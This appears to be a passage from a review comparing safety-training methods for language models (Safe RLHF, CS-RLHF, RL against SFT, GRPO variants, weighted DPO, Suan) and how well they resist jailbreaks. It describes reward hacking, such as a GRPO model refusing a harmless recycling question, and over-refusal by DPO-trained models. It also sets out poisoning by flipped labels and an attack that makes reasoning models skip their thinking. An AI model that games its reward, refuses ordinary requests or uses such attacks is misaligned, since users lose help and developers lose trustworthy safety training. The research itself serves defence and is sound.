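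Hu and colleagues' results suggest that pairing answers from different models does more damage than taking both answers from one other model. When they trained three models on pairs in which both answers came from Llama-2-7B, attacks succeeded 1.9%, 1.7% and 3.1% of the time, compared with 0.6%, 0.8% and 0.9% when each model learned from its own answers. Even with Llama-2-7B's answers, all three models were much safer than before preference training.

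Using only the model's own answers should also help against poisoning, because it stops outsiders from supplying the text, as Baumgärtner and colleagues' attacker did. But whoever controls the reward model that ranks the answers can still reverse the labels.

### Separating safety from helpfulness

One reward for everything lets a very helpful answer make up for being harmful. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, instead trains a reward model r for helpfulness and a cost model c for harm, then solves

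$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

where d is the highest average cost the developer will accept. Training subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and keeps adjusting that multiple as the average cost moves above or below d.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) criticises how Safe RLHF trains its cost model. The cost model learns partly from comparisons between answers, and a comparison between two safe answers still pushes one of them towards "harmful". Five answers to a prompt give five safety labels but ten comparisons, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. On 1,000 test prompts, the cost model classed only 94 of the Safe RLHF policy's answers as safe, although human reviewers confirmed that at least 714 were. It often reacted to words such as "dangerous" in refusals.

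Their replacement, CS-RLHF, trains the cost model on 2,500 answers that people labelled safe or unsafe under one written rule. An answer is unsafe if it contains information that could help someone cause harm, whatever the user says they intend. The examples include responses to jailbreaks. CS-RLHF also replaces the moving multiple with a fixed penalty λ that applies only above the limit:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\max\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - d,\ 0\big)$$

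The guarantee behind "certifiable" takes only a few steps to derive. The best policy under this objective must do at least as well as the best policy that stays within the limit, which pays no penalty. Its own penalty therefore can't exceed the extra reward it earns. If rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, that extra reward is at most $2R_{\max}$, and so

$$\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - d \;\le\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{\lambda}$$

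Pandit and colleagues give a limit half as large, which holds if rewards are never negative. With either limit, a larger λ keeps the average cost closer to d if training finds the best policy.

This is a weak guarantee against jailbreaks because it covers an average. Suppose d is 0.1 and 5% of the training prompts are jailbreaks. A policy could answer every jailbreak as harmfully as possible, at a cost of 1, and everything else safely, at a cost of 0. Its average cost would be 0.05, which is below d, so it would incur no penalty. The guarantee also depends on the cost model's scores and doesn't cover prompts unlike those in training. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their objective enforces safety on average and not for each answer.

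On 120 new jailbreak prompts, Safe RLHF gave 98 unsafe answers and CS-RLHF gave 14. But CS-RLHF's own cost model scored the answers, and PPO had trained the CS-RLHF policy against that same model, so some of the gap may reflect over-optimisation.

Human judges saw a smaller improvement. On 1,172 prompts, some of them jailbreaks, they rated CS-RLHF's answer less harmful 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times, with 40 ties. On XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound alarming, reviewers found that CS-RLHF refused 191 of 200 harmful requests and Safe RLHF refused 179. CS-RLHF did this without refusing more of the 250 harmless requests. It answered 225 of them, and Safe RLHF answered 221.

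These comparisons changed the cost model and the penalty together, so they don't show which one mattered more. The label set is small enough that a trusted team could check all 2,500 answers for poisoning by hand, but an attacker would need only 25 hostile labels to make up 1% of it.

### Does reinforcement learning beat imitation?

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, need safety training for the thoughts as well as the answer. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored lower on safety for its whole response than for its final answer alone. In Qwen3-8B, which can reason or reply directly, turning reasoning on lowered the safety score for questions about deception from 0.90 to 0.71.

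The experiments compared SFT with reinforcement learning on the prompts of STAR-1, a safety dataset for reasoning models. SFT trained the models to imitate STAR-1's example answers, which came from the larger DeepSeek-R1. Reinforcement learning used REINFORCE++, a relative of PPO without a value model, and a strong public reward model scored the reasoning and answer together. The experiments also tested SFT on two other datasets and contrastive pivot optimisation (CPO), which trains on preference pairs. In the table, AttaQ is a set of adversarial questions, and AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that regulations or company policies treat as risky. Higher scores are safer on both.

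| Training | DeepSeek-distilled 7B: AttaQ | DeepSeek-distilled 7B: AIR-Bench | Qwen3-8B: AttaQ | Qwen3-8B: AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| CPO on R2D-R1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

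Reinforcement learning scored best in every column, but its lead over SFT on STAR-1 was only 0.02 to 0.07. The choice of SFT dataset made a much larger difference, and SFT on SafeChain made Qwen3-8B considerably less safe than it was before fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning also preserved mathematical ability. The DeepSeek-distilled model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 46.3% to 49.5% with reinforcement learning and to 46.9% with SFT. But Qwen3-8B did slightly worse on graduate-level science questions after reinforcement learning than after SFT.

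Reinforcement learning may work better than SFT because the model learns from its own answers. SFT on STAR-1 raised the DeepSeek-distilled model's AttaQ score by 0.39 but raised that of Granite 4.0 Tiny, which has a different design and training history, by only 0.02. Jia and colleagues found that STAR-1's text was much less predictable to Granite, which fits the idea that a model learns less from text unlike its own. Granite also started from a higher score, so it had less room to improve. In Wang and colleagues' DPO experiments, models also learned safety better from their own answers than from another model's.

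The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the optimiser, because reinforcement learning also used a reward model to score new answers, while SFT used only fixed examples. It also doesn't directly measure resistance to jailbreaks, since Jia and colleagues say they focused on compliance with harmful requests and left out targeted adversarial attacks. They describe deliberative alignment, an earlier OpenAI method, as making final answers safer by having the model reason about a written policy. That method puts the rules into the reasoning, whereas Jia and colleagues use the reward model to determine which reasoning counts as safe.

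### When learning from its own answers goes wrong

In *f-GRPO & Beyond*, Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) report nearly the opposite, that purely on-policy training teaches safety poorly. They started from Qwen2.5 base models, which had been pre-trained but not safety-trained. For DPO and similar methods, they used preference pairs that teach a model to refuse harmful prompts and comply with harmless ones, but their on-policy methods had to rely on a small, older reward model trained on general preferences about helpfulness and harm.

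The study's most useful comparison involves six related losses. Each pushes apart the probabilities of good and bad answers, but measures the distance between them differently. Haldar and colleagues trained with each loss on fixed pairs, on sampled answers, and on an equal mixture:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hybrid}} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sampled}}, \qquad \lambda = \tfrac12$$

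The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model, and the three averages are over the six losses. GCG is an automated attack that optimises a string to add to the prompt, SALAD is a broad collection of harmful prompts, and IFEval tests whether a model follows ordinary instructions.

| Training | GCG success | SALAD success | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six losses, fixed pairs | 10.5% | 35.5% | 54.4% |
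| Six losses, half and half | 7.7% | 31.5% | 53.8% |
| Six losses, sampled answers only | 33.0% | 57.7% | 46.2% |
| DPO | 37.2% | 78.9% | 54.8% |
| GRPO | 62.2% | 66.5% | 46.8% |

Training only on sampled answers made GCG attacks succeed about three times as often as training on fixed pairs. Training on both gave the lowest average attack success rates and barely reduced instruction-following. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, fixed pairs alone did slightly better overall, so the advantage of mixing may depend on model size.

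On-policy training generally made models less resistant to jailbreaks, but the results varied widely with the loss. When models were trained only on sampled answers, GCG attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time under one loss and 56.3% under another. GRPO did worse than DPO against GCG but better on SALAD, so which of the two looks better depends on the benchmark.

Haldar and colleagues blame reward hacking, in which the policy exploits faults in a weak reward model. In their example, a smaller GRPO model refused to explain how recycling reduces a person's carbon footprint. This supports their account of lost usefulness but doesn't explain the poor safety scores, since blanket refusal should make attacks fail. Perhaps the model had learned only a superficial pattern of refusing, which an attack could easily break.

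GRPO's arithmetic may have made the weak reward model more harmful. Haldar and colleagues show that a simplified version of GRPO, without its usual limits on updates, moves in each round towards

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{a_t(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $a_t$ is the number of standard deviations by which an answer's reward exceeds the average. Take two equally likely answers whose scores differ by a meaningless 0.01. With β at 1, the ordinary RLHF objective changes their odds by about 1%. GRPO rescales the two scores to +1 and −1, however small the gap, and changes the odds by a factor of 7.4. A good reward model would make fewer meaningless distinctions for GRPO to magnify.

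The sampling barrier may also have hurt safety here. A base model rarely refuses, so on-policy training has few refusals to reward at first, whereas the fixed pairs already include them. Jia and colleagues' Qwen3-8B already had some safety training, and they used a much stronger reward model. These differences could explain why the two studies disagree, even if each is right about its own set-up. Rerunning Haldar and colleagues' comparison with the stronger reward model and a starting model that already refuses some requests would test this explanation.

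### Do finer-grained versions of DPO help?

Ordinary DPO treats a reasoning model's thoughts and answer as one block of text. Hu and colleagues noticed that about 15% of their models' failures combined sound reasoning with an unsafe answer, or faulty reasoning with a safe one. They therefore calculate a separate DPO loss for each part and combine the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = w_{\text{reason}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reason}} + w_{\text{answer}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}, \qquad w_{\text{reason}} = \frac{d_{\text{reason}}}{d_{\text{reason}}+d_{\text{answer}}}$$

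Here $d_{\text{reason}}$ and $d_{\text{answer}}$ are the differences in harmfulness between the chosen and rejected versions of each part, and $w_{\text{answer}}$ is defined the same way. If the reasoning differs by 1 point and the answer by 3, the answer gets three-quarters of the weight. If the chosen response has safer reasoning but a more harmful answer, the formula can give the answer a negative weight, which pushes the model towards the rejected answer.

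Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with weighted and ordinary DPO on the same data and found that weighting improved both safety and general ability. Their main results show a bigger advantage for some models, but in those results only the weighted version had the reasoning stage. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two pipelines ended at 0.8% and 1.0%, so weighting can't have added much.

They also warn that ordinary DPO may reduce a model's general ability, citing a drop in Mistral-7B's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, from 48.3% to 41.5%. The same table lists an identical post-DPO score and spread for Llama-2-7B. One of the two entries may be a copying error, so this example is weak evidence that DPO reduces general ability.

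The learning rate had as large an effect as any change to the loss. With weighted DPO on Llama-3.2-3B, the average attack success rate was 7.6% at the lowest learning rate tested, 0.6% at the best one and 6.9% at the highest. The highest also cut the MMLU score from 48.5% to 26.1%, close to guessing on a four-choice test. A carefully tuned new method can easily beat an older one with default settings.

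That concern applies to *Suan*, in which Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) tuned their own method but kept the published default settings for DPO and two of its variants. They trained eight base models on safety preferences. DPO and SafeDPO, a variant that uses labels for whether each answer is safe, gave the strongest protection against harmful requests. But models trained with either one also refused many more harmless requests and gave worse answers in general. IPO, the loss that did best against triggers in Fu and colleagues' poisoning tests, avoided needless refusals but made the models only slightly safer. Their method, Suan, came close to DPO's safety with far fewer needless refusals.

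Suan differs from DPO in how hard it pushes on each pair. The weight on a pair is

$$\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x) - \tau\big)$$

where $y_+$ is the answer marked as chosen, $y_-$ the one marked as rejected, and τ is 1 in the main experiments. DPO starts with equal weights on all pairs, but Suan almost ignores those that the model already gets right, which should reduce the pressure to refuse ever more firmly. A separate penalty keeps the probabilities of both answers close to the reference model's.

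This could make Suan easier to poison, because concentrating on the pairs a model gets wrong is sensible only if the labels are right. If a model prefers refusing to complying by a log-odds of 10, a correctly labelled pair has a weight of about 0.00002 and a flipped pair has a weight above 0.999. At the recommended setting, the separate penalty can contribute at most 0.05 to the push on either answer, too little to counteract a flipped pair. Cherednichenko and Klypa didn't set out to defend against hostile labels, and their results don't test this prediction.

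### Are these studies measuring the same thing?

The studies tested different kinds of prompt, so their results could differ even with the same optimiser and data. Only some checked that a safer model still answered harmless questions.

| Study | Prompts used to test safety | Check for needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Requests rewritten in 20 ways | None, only a test of knowledge |
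| Wang and colleagues | Harmful requests from AdvBench | None, only general benchmarks |
| Pandit and colleagues | Jailbreaks and XSTest | XSTest |
| Jia and colleagues | Adversarial questions and risky requests | None, only reasoning benchmarks |
| Haldar and colleagues | Optimised strings and SALAD | Indirect, through instruction-following |
| Cherednichenko and Klypa | Harmful requests from four benchmarks | XSTest and OR-Bench |

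A model can do well on knowledge and reasoning tests and still refuse harmless requests, so those tests can't replace a check for needless refusals. Cherednichenko and Klypa found that DPO made models safer partly by making them refuse too much, and some of the very low attack success rates in Hu and colleagues' study may also come from excessive refusal.

A model can also have a low attack success rate because it writes nonsense, which gives an attacker no useful help. Cherednichenko and Klypa found that the quality of the DPO model's answers collapsed when β was 0.01, which made its attack success rate uninformative.

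### What happens when the attacker adapts?

A fixed list of jailbreaks shows how a model handles those jailbreaks. A real attacker can see that one has failed and try another. In Hu and colleagues' best Llama-2-7B model, each of the 20 rewritings worked 3.4% of the time on average. If the successes were independent, an attacker who tried all 20 on the same request would succeed with probability

$$1 - (1-0.034)^{20} \approx 0.50$$

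Their Llama-3.1-8B model had an average rate of 0.8%, so the figure would be about 15%. The true figures are probably lower, because the same few requests may account for many of the successes. Still, averaging over attacks can make a model look much safer than it would be against one persistent person. Wei and colleagues' success rates also rose when they took the most effective type of prompt for each request.

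A stronger test uses an attack designed for the specific defence. Hu and colleagues' models depend on reasoning before they answer, so an obvious attack is to make them skip that step. The researchers tried this by ending the prompt with a marker that signals the end of reasoning, and they report that the models stayed safe. But this was a single fixed attack that they chose themselves, and an outsider with time to experiment might find a more effective one.

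A developer could also make training adaptive by having one model search for jailbreaks while another learns to refuse them, so that each round includes the attacks that worked in the previous one. This would address the narrow coverage of safety data more directly than a fixed collection such as WildJailbreak. But the defending model would learn only from attacks that the other model finds. Bukharin and colleagues' Adv-RM has the same limit when it repairs reward models.

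Results from commercial chatbots don't show which training methods work. Cherednichenko and Klypa observe that the leading companies rely on several layers of safeguards and disclose little about them, while open models trained with published methods remain highly vulnerable to new jailbreaks. Suppose a company's model complies with 20% of jailbreaks and a separate classifier blocks 95% of the harmful answers. Users would receive harmful answers to 1% of jailbreaks, the same as from a model that complied with 1% and had no classifier. Researchers would have to test the company's model with the classifier switched off to measure how much of the protection came from RLHF.
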